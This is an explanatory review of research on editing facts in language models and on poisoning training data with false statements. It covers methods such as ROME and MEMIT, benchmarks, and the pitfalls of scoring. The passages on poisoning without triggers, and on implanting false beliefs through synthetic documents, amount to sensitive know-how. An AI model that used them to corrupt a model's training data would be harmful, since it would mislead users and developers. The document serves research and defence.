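# How edited and poisoned facts affect related answers in fine-tuned language models

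## What it means for a changed fact to spread

A large language model learns to predict the next piece of text from an enormous body of writing, and in the process it becomes able to answer factual questions, such as who wrote a book or which city is a country's capital. People can change those answers after training, for example to update the model or run an experiment. False text in the training data can also change them without the developer's knowledge. In either case, the change rarely affects only one answer. Facts depend on one another, so a new answer to one question should change the answers to some others, and in practice it often changes unrelated answers.

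How far a changed fact spreads matters to several groups. A model's knowledge is largely fixed after its initial training (*Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory*, 2026), so people who maintain models want updates that reach everything the new fact implies and leave everything else unchanged. People who protect training data need to know which other answers a false document affects, because testing only the question it directly answers would miss them. Some safety researchers implant false beliefs deliberately. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) presents control over a model's factual beliefs as a possible safety tool, provided that the model treats the implanted claim as real knowledge and doesn't merely repeat it. Proposed uses include creating scenarios that would tempt a misaligned model to reveal itself, and corrupting a model's hazardous technical knowledge.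 An implanted belief would be of little use for either if the model dropped it when questioned indirectly.

### Facts and how a model holds them

Researchers usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, (s, r, o). The triple (France, capital, Paris) means that the capital of France is Paris. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) gives the example (Beyoncé, latest album, *Cowboy Carter*). Changing a fact means replacing the object, so that (France, capital, Paris) becomes (France, capital, Berlin). This works best for relations with a single right answer. A person can have several siblings, and *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) notes that a new sibling should be added to the existing ones.

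A model has weights, a very large set of numbers that determine how probable each possible next word is, rather than a list of triples. It "holds" the fact about France if it continues "The capital of France is" with "Paris" and does much the same when the question is worded differently. One forum post, *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief*, describes what models have as "belief-like behavioral tendencies" and treats measuring them as the core difficulty in this kind of work.

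Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, studied how such tendencies form. They resumed ordinary next-word training on partly trained versions of OLMo, an open language model, and inserted passages about invented things, such as a government of Mars, up to ten times at intervals of a hundred training steps. After each step, they measured the probability the model gave to the correct final words of a set of test sentences. This probability jumped shortly after each encounter with the passage, then fell as the model trained on other text. On this account, a model builds up knowledge of a fact when it encounters the fact often enough for the gains to exceed the losses. Chang and colleagues suggest that a model never learns facts that appear too rarely, however long training continues.

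The jump was largest for a test sentence that repeated the passage word for word, smaller for a paraphrase, and smallest for a sentence that combined several statements from the passage. When the passage was worded differently each time, the gap between exact repetition and paraphrase almost closed. So even in ordinary training, learning to complete a sentence is easier than learning to use the information in it, and the same should hold for a fact that someone changes later.

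### Ways of changing a fact

The most targeted methods alter selected weights directly. ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) treats one of the network's feed-forward layers as a kind of memory that maps a subject to its attributes, and computes a small correction to that layer so that the prompt about France's capital yields "Berlin". Its successor, MEMIT, spreads the correction over several layers and can make thousands of edits at once. A third method, MEND, trains a separate network to convert the ordinary training signal into a local change.

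To fine-tune a model on short statements, the experimenter writes the new fact as many brief sentences or question-and-answer pairs. The usual training procedure then adjusts whatever weights reduce the error, without first searching for the right place to make the change. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, used 150 such pairs for each changed fact. They added 400 neutral factual pairs and 100 from outside the domain to keep the model from overfitting to the new fact.

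Continued pretraining returns to the original objective, predicting the next word in plain text. The text can range from long, varied documents to single sentences. Slocum and colleagues used a technique called synthetic document fine-tuning, training on 40,000 machine-written documents, all written as if a false claim were true, and as many ordinary web pages. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) used single sentences of 8 to 20 tokens (words or pieces of words), which puts its experiments somewhere between continued pretraining and fine-tuning on statements. A new fact can also be put in the prompt, but this leaves the weights unchanged and lasts only as long as the prompt, so it serves mainly as a comparison.

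Both kinds of training can be done with full fine-tuning, which can change every weight, or with a lighter method, LoRA (low-rank adaptation). LoRA freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. A weight matrix W becomes W + AB, up to a scaling factor, where A has only r columns, B has only r rows, and r is far smaller than either dimension of W. For a square matrix with 4,096 rows and r = 16, LoRA trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The survey *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) reports evidence that LoRA keeps a model closer to its original behaviour and reduces forgetting. But training fewer weights may not keep a changed fact from affecting other answers. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned models on thousands of facts new to them, and accuracy on other facts that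 the models had known fell by about 15 percentage points. LoRA at a range of sizes did little better than standard fine-tuning.

### Edits, poisoning and triggers

An edit is a deliberate change to one fact that a model holds, whatever the method. Poisoning means placing false or manipulated examples in training data. The mechanics can be identical, but the two differ in who makes the change and whether they have permission. A developer who trains a model on "The capital of France is Berlin" to see what happens is editing it, while an outsider who gets the same sentence into the developer's training data is poisoning it, even though the weights change in the same way. Evidence about edits therefore bears on poisoning, but the circumstances differ. An editor usually picks a fact the model knows and checks that the change took hold, whereas false text in a large collection has to compete with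 any true text there.

Much of the research on poisoning concerns triggers, where the attacker ties some behaviour to a chosen phrase and the model behaves normally until that phrase appears in a prompt. A tester who doesn't know the phrase may see nothing wrong. The main concern here is false text without a trigger, which can produce a false answer whenever anyone asks about France. A direct question is therefore more likely to expose the problem, but any task that draws on the fact might also go wrong, and nothing in the prompt shows which tasks will.

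### One changed fact, six questions

Suppose that after training, the model says that the capital of France is Berlin (a sentence from Tian and Rizoiu's experiments). This change should affect its answers to some of the questions below but not others.

| Kind of question | Example | Should the answer change? |
|---|---|---|
| Target question | What is the capital of France? | Yes, from Paris to Berlin |
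| Target question, reworded | Which city does the French Republic have as its capital? | Yes, from Paris to Berlin |
| Entailed question | Which river flows through the capital of France? | Yes, from the Seine to the Spree |
| Entailed question | What is the capital of the country in which Marseille lies? | Yes, from Paris to Berlin |
| Neighbour question | What is the capital of Spain? | No, it stays Madrid |
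| Unrelated question | What is the population of Poland? | No |

A target question asks directly for the changed fact, in any wording. Rewording the question can reveal that a model has learned little more than a string of words.

An entailed question is one whose correct answer would change if the new fact were true. Both examples in the table are two-hop questions, which require chaining two facts. To answer the river question, the model has to get from France to Berlin, then from Berlin to the Spree. The changed fact comes first, and Berlin, which isn't named in the question, is the bridge entity. In the Marseille question, the bridge entity is France and the changed fact comes second. Cohen and colleagues test these two arrangements separately. Other entailments follow from logic. For example, if someone's mother changes, so do their siblings, and if Berlin is now the capital of France,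 Paris no longer is.

Neighbour questions are about a similar fact, such as the same relation for another subject. In a typical case from *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues, 2023), an edit makes English the native language of the French actress Danielle Darrieux. The model is then asked for the native language of Montesquieu, which should still be French. Cohen and colleagues use the question about Poland to illustrate a fact that an edit to France's capital should not change. Their benchmark doesn't check such distant facts, because there are too many of them and no automatic way to decide which ones an edit should affect.

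That last difficulty also arises for facts closely related to the edit. If an edit makes Berlin the capital of France, the triple doesn't determine the capital of Germany. The German government might sit elsewhere, France might have annexed the city, or the two countries might share it. Hase and colleagues call this the problem of many possible worlds. In their example, a model learns that Obama and Trudeau are compatriots, but both might be American, Canadian, or something else. Researchers get around the problem in different ways. Cohen and colleagues test only consequences that follow from hand-written rules and lie within two steps of the edit. Slocum and colleagues write a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the false claim is true, which settles many of the open questions in advance. In both cases someone has decided what the new fact implies, and any measurement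 of how well the change spreads depends on that decision.

### Propagation and spillover

Propagation means that the model's answers to questions that depend on the new fact change as that fact implies. Spillover means that the edit changes answers that the new fact gives no reason to change. Suppose an edit makes Berlin the capital of France. If the model now says that the Spree flows through the capital of France, the edit has propagated. If it says that Berlin is the capital of Spain, the edit has spilled over. If it says that the Danube flows through the capital of France, the old answer is gone but the edit has not propagated. This last outcome is common. When Cohen and colleagues sorted samples of failed answers after edits, they found that the model had kept its original answer in at most 32% of them. In the rest, it declined to answer or gave a wrong or irrelevant answer.

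The literature tends to use "ripple effect" both for changes that should happen and for unintended ones, which makes it easy to misread. Cohen and colleagues use the term for changes that should happen. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) uses it only for unintended changes, and separates those that concern the same entity (for example, the model starts to name German as the language of France) from those that affect seemingly unrelated facts because the model represents them in similar ways internally.

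Spillover can also appear only with certain prompts. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues used ROME to edit a small model, GPT-2-medium, so that it placed the Louvre in Rome. When a prompt mentioned the Louvre first, the edited model completed "Obama was born in" with "Rome". A test that asked about Obama without mentioning the museum could easily have missed this.

A single edit can propagate too little and also spill over into facts it should leave alone. A model edited to say that Berlin is the capital of France might still say that the Seine runs through France's capital, and also make Berlin the capital of Spain. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, measured both effects for five editing methods on GPT-J, an older model with six billion weights. On average, 62.5% of the facts that should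 have changed did so, and 64.7% of the facts that should have stayed the same went wrong. For four of the five methods, the share of missed changes and the share of damaged facts add up to more than 100%. That couldn't happen if each edit failed in only one of the two ways, so some edits must have failed in both. The methods showed no consistent trade-off between the two effects, since the one with the most propagation (68.2%) also had the least spillover (54.5%).

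Training on false statements has similar effects. Zhang and colleagues linked facts that share an entity into a large graph, and found that fine-tuning on a false fact turned correct answers wrong as far as five links away. They counted every answer that flipped, so the count may include a few that the new fact implies. Tian and Rizoiu trained eight models on false statements about the capitals of countries, including France, with 1,000 statements per country. In direct comparisons, the models then favoured the false capital 95.8% to 100% of the time. The models were also tested in a guessing game, in which a fixed rule picked a city from the model's answers to questions such as whether the capital of France was one of four listed cities. The rule picked the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than with models trained in the same way on true statements, yet accuracy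 in the game fell by 3.3 to 26.4 points. The largest loss was in Gemma-2-9B, where the false capital accounted for only 10.3 of the 26.4 points. Some of the rest may come from the game itself, because the rule can pick a third city when some of a model's answers fit Paris and others fit Berlin.

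## How answers to target and related questions are scored

The eight models trained on false capitals seemed to have adopted them almost fully in a direct comparison, but to have changed only slightly in the guessing game. Part of that gap comes from how each test scores a model's output. Researchers use several scoring methods, and two of them can lead to opposite conclusions about the same model.

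### CounterFact: which of two answers is more probable

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced ROME and CounterFact, a benchmark of 21,919 false facts for testing edits. They chose replacements to which the unedited model gave low probability, because easier replacements make an editing method look better than it is. *Propagating Knowledge Updates to LMs Through Distillation* (2023) illustrates the three main scores with an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome. Each score compares the probabilities that the edited model gives to the two cities.

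| Score | Prompt | The model passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | The Eiffel Tower is in | P(Rome) > P(Paris) |
| Paraphrase | The location of the Eiffel Tower is | P(Rome) > P(Paris) |
| Neighbourhood | The Louvre is in | P(Paris) > P(Rome) |

Each score is the percentage of cases that pass. For the neighbourhood score, *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) averages first over the neighbour prompts for each edit and then over edits, so each edit counts equally regardless of how many neighbour prompts it has. Magnitude versions of the scores average the difference between the two probabilities instead.

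Meng and colleagues combine the three percentages in a harmonic mean, 3 / (1/E + 1/P + 1/N), so one low score reduces the result sharply. For example, GPT-J with ordinary fine-tuning scored 100% on efficacy (E), 96.6% on paraphrases (P) and 10.3% on neighbours (N). The arithmetic mean is 69%, while the harmonic mean is 25.5%.

Unedited GPT-J already fails some neighbour prompts and scores 83.0%, so a neighbourhood score of 79% after editing is a net loss of four points. It doesn't mean that the edit damaged 21% of the neighbours.

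The bigger weakness is that these scores compare only two answers. Suppose the edited model gives Rome 3%, Paris 2% and Seattle 60%. It passes the efficacy test because Rome beats Paris, but it will probably answer "Seattle" when asked where the Eiffel Tower is. The neighbourhood score has the same problem, since an edit that makes the model place the Louvre in Lyon doesn't lower the score as long as Paris still beats Rome. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, call the comparison overly permissive for this reason. *Propagating Knowledge Updates* uses a stricter variant that puts the edit before the neighbour prompt, as in "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome. The Louvre is in". This detects spillover that appears only when the prompt mentions the edited subject.

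CounterFact also scores longer generated text in two ways. Consistency is the similarity between the model's text about the subject and reference texts about things that really have the new property. Fluency is the entropy of two- and three-word sequences, which falls when a model repeats itself. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) divides fluency by the unedited model's value, which makes the score easier to interpret. But CounterFact has no entailed questions, so a model could score perfectly without propagating the edit.

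### RippleEdits: six kinds of consequence

Cohen and colleagues built RippleEdits to test the facts that an edit implies. It has 2,000 edits based on recent changes in the knowledge base Wikidata, 1,000 edits to randomly chosen facts and 1,000 edits about popular subjects, with roughly 19 to 27 questions per edit. In their running example, the musician Prince gains an invented sibling, Nicholas Carminowe.

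| Criterion | What should hold after the edit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Facts that follow by a logical rule change too | Prince is a sibling of Nicholas Carminowe |
| Compositionality I | The new fact combines with facts about the new object | The professions of Prince's siblings include Carminowe's |
| Compositionality II | The new fact combines with facts that lead to the subject | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records include Carminowe |
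| Subject aliasing | The edit holds under the subject's other names | Carminowe is a sibling of Prince Roger Nelson |
| Preservation | Other correct objects remain | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling |
| Relation specificity | Other facts about the subject remain | Prince's mother is the same person |

Logical generalisation and the two compositionality criteria measure propagation, while preservation and relation specificity measure spillover. Subject aliasing is a reworded target question.

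Cohen and colleagues let the model generate up to 20 tokens and mark the answer correct if the text contains any accepted name for the right answer. This allows for unusual wording, but it also passes a response that names both the old object and the new one. On Preservation questions, one match is enough, so a model passes even if it can name only one of the remaining siblings.

The overall average gives all six criteria equal weight, even though popular subjects have about eight relation specificity questions per edit and only one preservation question per two edits. The average can be high even when edits propagate poorly. When the experimenters put the new fact in its prompt, GPT-3 averaged 77.7% on popular subjects, but it scored 100% on both subject aliasing and preservation and only 31.0% on logical generalisation.

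### MQuAKE: chains of facts

*MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) focuses on questions that chain two to four facts, where the object of each fact is the subject of the next. One example is where the employer of WALL-E's creator has its headquarters. The original answer is Emeryville, because Andrew Stanton created the film and worked for Pixar, which is based there. One edit makes James Watt the creator, and another moves the University of Glasgow to Beijing. Watt worked for that university, so the answer should now be Beijing. Neither edit states who employed Watt, so the model has to supply that fact itself.

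The benchmark has three measures:

- Edit-wise success is the share of edited facts that the model gives correctly when asked directly.
- Instance-wise accuracy is the share of cases in which the model knows every fact in the updated chain, asked one at a time.
- Multi-hop accuracy is the share of cases in which the model answers the chained question correctly in at least one of three wordings.

A case counts as correct if the model gives the new answer to at least one of three wordings of the question, which inflates the score. A model with a 30% chance of answering each wording correctly would pass 1 − 0.7³, or 66%, of the cases if its three answers were independent. Answers to different wordings of one question tend to agree, so the inflation is smaller in practice, but a reader can't tell how much smaller from the score alone. *Knowledge Editing for Multi-Hop Question Answering Using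 Semantic Analysis* (2025) also reports the share of individual questions answered correctly, which avoids this problem.

A model can also reach the right answer through wrong intermediate steps. *PokeMQA* (2023) therefore adds hop-wise accuracy, which counts an answer only if every intermediate answer is also right. This requires the model to write out its steps, which changes the task because a fact the model has just written down is easier to use than one it has to recall without writing it out.

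Multi-hop accuracy after an edit should be compared with the model's accuracy before editing, not with 100%. Zhong and colleagues kept only chains whose individual facts GPT-J could recall, yet GPT-J answered only 40.5% of the chained questions before any editing, so a score of 35% after an edit would be a small loss. In September 2024 the benchmark's creators corrected its 3,000-case subset because some cases conflicted with others, so older results for many simultaneous edits may not be comparable with newer ones.

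### Ending in the new object or passing through it

Two-hop questions test different abilities depending on whether the edited fact is the final answer or an intermediate step. Suppose a model is trained to say that Berlin is the capital of France. When asked for the capital of the country where Marseille is located, it should answer Berlin, the word it was trained to produce. When asked which river runs through the capital of France, it has to get from Berlin to the Spree, which need not appear anywhere in the training text.

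*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) separately scores questions whose answer is the new object and questions that use the new object as an intermediate step. Models trained with plain fine-tuning answered 81% to 89% of the first kind correctly and about 30% of the second. The higher score may be inflated. In 25% to 56% of their errors on the second kind, the fine-tuned models gave the new object itself, such as "Japan" when the question asked for a head of state, and the same habit would be scored as correct on a question whose answer is Japan.

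In Shi's test set for the model Qwen2.5-7B, 241 of the 300 two-hop questions end in the new object. A model that answered 85% of those and 30% of the other 59 correctly would average 74%. If the two counts were reversed, the same model would average 41%. A multi-hop average therefore means little unless the mixture of questions is known, and a difference between averages on two test sets may mostly reflect their different mixtures. RippleEdits allows the two kinds of question to be scored separately, because its Compositionality I questions pass through the new object and its Compositionality II questions end in it.

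Shi calls accuracy on pass-through questions bridge accuracy. Composition retention is the same accuracy measured only on chains that the original model could complete with the old facts. The original models completed only about half of the chains, so a bridge accuracy of 30% is a drop from their level, but a smaller one than a comparison with 100% would suggest.

### The log-likelihood difference

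CounterFact's pass or fail discards the size of the gap between two answers. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Layer of Truth*, keep it. For a question with a true answer and a false one, they compute

ΔLL = log P(true answer | question) − log P(false answer | question).

A positive ΔLL means that the model assigns a higher probability to the true answer than to the false one. With natural logarithms, a ΔLL of 2.3 means that the true answer is about ten times as probable as the false one, and −2.3 means the reverse.

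The size of the margin can show a change that its sign does not. Tian and Rizoiu looked at capitals that their smallest model still got right in a direct comparison after 500 false statements per country. The average margin in favour of the truth had shrunk from 18.4 to 0.15 log units per token. Counting right and wrong answers would have shown no change for these countries, although a small further shift could have made many of the answers wrong.

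Answers of more than one token raise a difficulty. The log-probability of an answer is the sum, token by token, of the log-probability of each token given the question and the earlier tokens of the answer. Churina and colleagues use this sum and describe it as comparable across lengths, but every extra token can only lower it, so it favours short answers. Most of their answers are a single token, which probably limits the harm. Tian and Rizoiu use the average per token in their direct comparisons. With t and f as the averages for the true and false answers, the preference for the false one is

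exp(f) / (exp(t) + exp(f)),

and a value above one half counts as a failure.

Averaging token log-probabilities introduces a different bias, toward answers with predictable endings. Suppose one answer is a single token with log-probability −2, and another has three tokens with −3, −0.1 and −0.1. The short answer has the higher sum (−2 against −3.2), but the long one has the higher average (about −1.07 against −2), only because its last two tokens are easy to predict. Liu and colleagues give the example of "Massachusetts Institute of Technology". Given the first word, a model assigns the rest a high probability almost regardless of the question. A high average may therefore reflect familiarity with a phrase more than knowledge of the fact.

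Whatever the normalisation, ΔLL shares CounterFact's restriction to two candidates.

### Leaving out questions the model could never answer

Questions that depend on facts the model never knew add failures unrelated to the edit and dilute any real effect. For example, a model that never knew which river flows through Berlin will fail the river question even if the edit worked, and a model that never knew Montesquieu's native language can't lose that knowledge to spillover.

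The dilution can be severe. Many experimenters use ZsRE, a question-answering dataset, to check unrelated facts. When Liu and colleagues asked an unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct 2,000 of its questions, another model judged that only about 33% of the replies agreed with the dataset's answers. This may help explain why, in Meng and colleagues' tests, accuracy on unrelated ZsRE facts stayed between 23.2% and 24.9% for every editing method, against 24.2% before editing. Meng and colleagues attribute this instead to randomly chosen facts being too far from the edit to be affected. Under either explanation, the score could hardly have shown damage from editing.

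Cohen and colleagues keep only edits that succeeded and test questions that the model answered correctly before the edit. Researchers have to repeat this filtering for each model. MQuAKE's filter guarantees that GPT-J can recall every fact in a chain, but Vicuna-7B could recall all of them in only 62.4% of cases.

Filtering keeps only questions about facts the model already knew well. In RippleEdits, it kept 29% of the questions about recent facts and 71% of those about popular subjects for GPT-2, compared with 55% and 94% for GPT-3, so the two models' scores are based on different questions. A propagation rate calculated only over successful edits also leaves out the failed ones. If half the edits succeed and 40% of their consequences follow, successful edits produce only 20% of all the intended consequences. A strict filter can also leave very few cases. For one test of generated two-hop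 answers, Tian and Rizoiu required that the truthfully trained model answer correctly in two formats, that the poisoned model name the false capital, and that the models know the relevant fact about that city. Only four of 348 prompts qualified.

Liu and colleagues would avoid answer keys altogether when measuring spillover. They compare the model's probabilities for the next token before the edit, p, with those after it, q, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

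D(p, q) = Σ p(w) log [p(w) / q(w)],

where the sum runs over all possible tokens w. If nothing has changed, D is zero. This works even where the model was wrong to begin with, and it registers a shift towards any answer. It can't distinguish harm from a harmless change of wording, though. A model that now begins with "MIT" where it used to begin with "Massachusetts" has moved a long way by this measure and still gives the same answer.

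### Comparing likelihoods, generating text and judging it

Likelihood comparison, the method behind CounterFact and ΔLL, checks which of two given answers the model assigns a higher probability. In free generation, the model writes its own response, and a matching rule, a person or a second language model decides what answer the text gives.

Strict matching can reject almost all correct answers. Among the ZsRE questions that Llama-3-8B-Instruct had answered correctly according to the judge, only 0.5% passed a test requiring the dataset's exact tokens to be the model's top choice at each position. Scoring each token separately raises the figure to 40.6%, but this barely distinguishes these questions from the ones the model got wrong, which score 37.6%.

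Tian and Rizoiu found that likelihood and generation can disagree on the same question. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on false capitals for 12 countries. In direct comparisons, the model preferred the false capital for all 12. When a prompt asked it to name the city, a rule that accepted only a bare city name counted one false answer, while a looser rule that also accepted full sentences about the right country counted six in the same responses. A prompt asking for a one-sentence statement produced 11 false answers. Across these two generation prompts, the true capital scored higher for 10 of the 17 false answers. None of the three models compared asserted the true capital when the false one scored higher, so in these runs a likelihood test would have made the models look more accurate than their answers were.

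Churina and colleagues label each generated answer as correct, poisoned or ambiguous, where ambiguous means that it matches neither the correct nor the poisoned answer. Typically 25% to 35% of answers were ambiguous, and a two-way comparison cannot represent them.

A human or machine judge can recognise that "MIT" and the full name are the same answer. Judges can usually settle a narrow question about a named fact, but may not be able to settle a general question about quality. Two people labelling generated answers about capitals for Tian and Rizoiu agreed on 656 of 660. When they labelled whether longer passages about bushfires were responsive to the prompt, they agreed on 126 of 240, little better than chance.

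### When the test supplies the answer

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, found a more basic problem with many tests of edits, which used teacher forcing, a procedure borrowed from training. Suppose the right answer is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen". The test gives the model the question and checks the first token it predicts. It then adds the correct token to the prompt, whatever the model predicted, and checks the next one. Even if the model starts with the wrong name, it predicts each later token from the correct beginning of the answer. In ordinary use, the model continues from its own output, so an early mistake usually makes the rest of the answer wrong.

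Yang and colleagues built QAEdit, a set of 19,249 questions from three established question-answering datasets, and tested six editing methods on questions that the models had got wrong before editing. Averaged over methods and models, success was 95.6% under the usual procedure and 38.9% when the models generated their own answers and a judge marked them. Success also fell on the older benchmarks, from 95.6% to 43.8% on ZsRE and from 96.5% to 55.7% on CounterFact, so the new questions weren't the main cause of the drop.

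The overall drop mixes several changes, which Yang and colleagues then made one at a time on Llama-3-8B. Figures for ROME give a sense of their relative size:

| Change to the test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Add task instructions to the prompt | 98.5% | 93.0% |
| Let the model continue from its own tokens, with instructions | 93.0% | 85.1% |
| Replace token matching with a judge, with instructions | 85.1% | 78.3% |
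| Let the model decide where to stop, with instructions | 78.3% | 55.6% |

The largest single drop in scores comes from the stopping point. Teacher forcing reveals the length of the correct answer as well as its words, because the test ends when the correct answer ends. Without it, an edited model often keeps writing after the answer. When asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, one model repeated Röntgen's name over and over. Another answered a question about April Fools' Day with "April 1st", as intended, but then added that April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd.

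The repeated name is useless as an answer, but it is decent evidence that the edit put the name in the weights. The April answer contradicts itself. Someone deciding whether to deploy an edited model should count both as failures, while someone studying whether a fact has entered the weights might reasonably count only the April answer. Teacher forcing doesn't suit either purpose well, because it hides both the errors and the difference between them.

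### Matched controls and excess transitions

All the scores so far describe a model after training. To attribute a change to the false content, an experimenter also has to know what the training would have done without it. A matched control is a model that goes through the same training on the same amount of text, with true statements in place of the false ones. In Tian and Rizoiu's experiments with capitals, the two sets of training text differ only in the capitals they name. They have the same number of lines, in the same order and from the same templates, and both runs use the same schedule and random seed.

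The control can change the conclusion completely. Qwen3.5-9B-Base scored 77.35% on MMLU, a general test of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, before any of this training. After training on a false capital it scored 72.97%, which looks like broad damage from a single falsehood. The matched control, trained on the true capital, scored 73.28%. Writing 0 for the original model, C for the control and P for the poisoned model, the loss splits into two parts:

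Acc(P) − Acc(0) = [Acc(C) − Acc(0)] + [Acc(P) − Acc(C)]

or, in percentage points, −4.4 = −4.1 − 0.3. Nearly all of the decline came from the extra training, and the remaining 0.3 points are within the range of chance. A more extreme case involved Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a task that required the answer A or B. After false training it gave invalid output on 648 of 768 prompts. After truthful training it did so on all 768.

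Even truthful training doesn't produce one fixed result. Two models trained on identical true statements will differ on some questions merely because their random seeds differ. Tian and Rizoiu estimate this noise with a second truthful model. Call the truthful models A and B and the poisoned one P, and let T(X, Y) be the share of all test items on which model X is right and model Y picks the false answer. The excess transition rate is

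T_excess = T(A, P) − ½ [T(A, B) + T(B, A)].

The term in brackets covers both directions because neither truthful model has a better claim to be the starting point.

For 15 combinations of country and training run, the smallest model still preferred the true capital when asked directly after false training, so a direct test would have passed these facts. The guessing game had 25 rounds for each combination, 375 in all. In 26 rounds (6.9%), the truthful model picked the true capital and the poisoned model picked the false one. Such switches averaged 3 rounds (0.8%) between the two truthful models. The formula subtracts the second rate from the first, which gives an excess of 6.1 percentage points.

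The subtraction is only approximate. A and P share a random seed while B has its own, so chance may produce larger differences between A and B than between A and P. If so, the formula subtracts too much and understates the effect. The formula also counts only moves from the true answer to the false one. The net change, which is the false answer's share in P minus its share in A, also includes moves from other wrong answers and subtracts moves away from the false answer. The two measures are therefore not interchangeable. For the same small model at 1,000 false statements per country, the net change was 14.4 points and the excess was 8.9.

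### What one average can hide

The table below uses invented numbers. Models X and Y received the same edit, and each answers the same 100 questions. The matched control was trained on the true fact, and its answers to the entailed questions count as right if they match the old answers.

| Kind of question (all figures invented) | Questions | Model X right | Model Y right | Matched control right |
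|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 50 | 50 | 33 | 50 |
| Entailed, ending in the new object | 10 | 8 | 6 | 8 |
| Entailed, passing through the new object | 20 | 2 | 12 | 12 |
| Neighbour | 20 | 10 | 19 | 19 |
| **All questions** | **100** | **70** | **70** | **89** |

Both edited models average 70%. Model X states the new fact perfectly but fails 18 of the 20 questions that require using it. It also gets half of the neighbour questions wrong, while the control misses only one. Model Y states the new fact less reliably, but it uses the fact about as well as the control uses the old one, and its neighbour answers are unaffected. A harmonic mean over target, entailed and neighbour accuracy separates the models, at 50% for X and 71% for Y, but only the separate rows show that X's problems are propagation and spillover, while Y's is learning the fact.

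## Benchmark tests of single edited facts

Most of the early evidence on how edits affect related answers comes from experiments that write one new fact, expressed as a subject-relation-object triple, directly into a model's weights. How these methods work explains much of how they fail.

### How ROME writes a fact

The models are transformers, networks that pass text through a stack of layers. Each token has a hidden state, a list of numbers that every layer updates in two ways. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network transforms each token's state separately. ROME is based on the idea that feed-forward networks in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject when they process its name.

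*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* looks for the right layer with a procedure called causal tracing, which runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". The first run is normal, and the model predicts "Seattle". In the second, the experimenter adds random noise to the tokens of "Space Needle", which usually destroys the answer. The third run keeps the noise but restores one hidden state from the first run, at one token and one layer. If "Seattle" becomes much more probable again, that state carried the relevant information. The recovery is the state's indirect effect:

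IE = P(Seattle | noise, one state restored) − P(Seattle | noise)

Across 1,000 statements in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, feed-forward outputs had a peak effect of 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. ROME therefore edits a feed-forward network in a middle layer (layer 6 by default in GPT-J). But according to *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) found that where tracing locates a fact doesn't correlate with where edits succeed, so the tracing result may matter less for choosing which layer to edit.

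To write the fact, ROME treats one weight matrix W in the chosen network as a lookup table that converts an input vector, the key, into an output vector, the value. The edit has three steps:

1. Find the key. The program places the subject's name after 50 short random texts and averages the input to W at the last token of the name. This gives k\*.
2. Find the value. A search by gradient descent looks for an output vector, v\*, that makes the model complete the prompt with the new object. A penalty discourages changes to what the model predicts after "Space Needle is a", so that the subject remains the same kind of thing.
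3. Change the matrix so that the key now yields the value:

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

C summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text. Multiplying Ŵ by k\* gives exactly v\*. For any other key k, the edit changes the output by Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk, which is close to zero if k has little in common with k\*. Other subjects usually have different keys, so the edit should barely affect them.

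Editing one fact about a subject can affect answers to other questions about that subject. A token's state can only draw on earlier tokens, so the key at "Needle" is the same in "The Space Needle is in downtown" and "The Space Needle opened in". The model therefore retrieves the same altered value for both prompts, and only the later layers can keep the new city out of an answer about the opening date.

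### MEMIT and AlphaEdit

ROME forces one new key to give one new value. MEMIT, which *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* introduced, instead looks for the matrix with the smallest total error over many old and new associations. The change to W is

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

where the columns of K₁ are the new keys, R is the gap between the desired values and those that W currently gives, and C₀ stands for the keys already in use. A larger C₀ protects old associations more strongly, at the expense of the new ones. In GPT-J, MEMIT divides the work among six layers. Layer 3 makes up about a sixth of the gap, layer 4 about a fifth of what remains, and so on to layer 8.

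MEMIT handles many edits better than ROME. After 10,000 edits to GPT-J with facts from ZsRE, the model edited with MEMIT gave 96.7% of the new answers, while the model edited one fact at a time with ROME gave 21.0%. Accuracy on unrelated facts was 27.0% before editing, 26.6% after MEMIT and 0.9% after ROME. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) found that MEMIT also damages GPT-J when edits are made one at a time, with the neighbourhood score falling continuously as edits accumulate.

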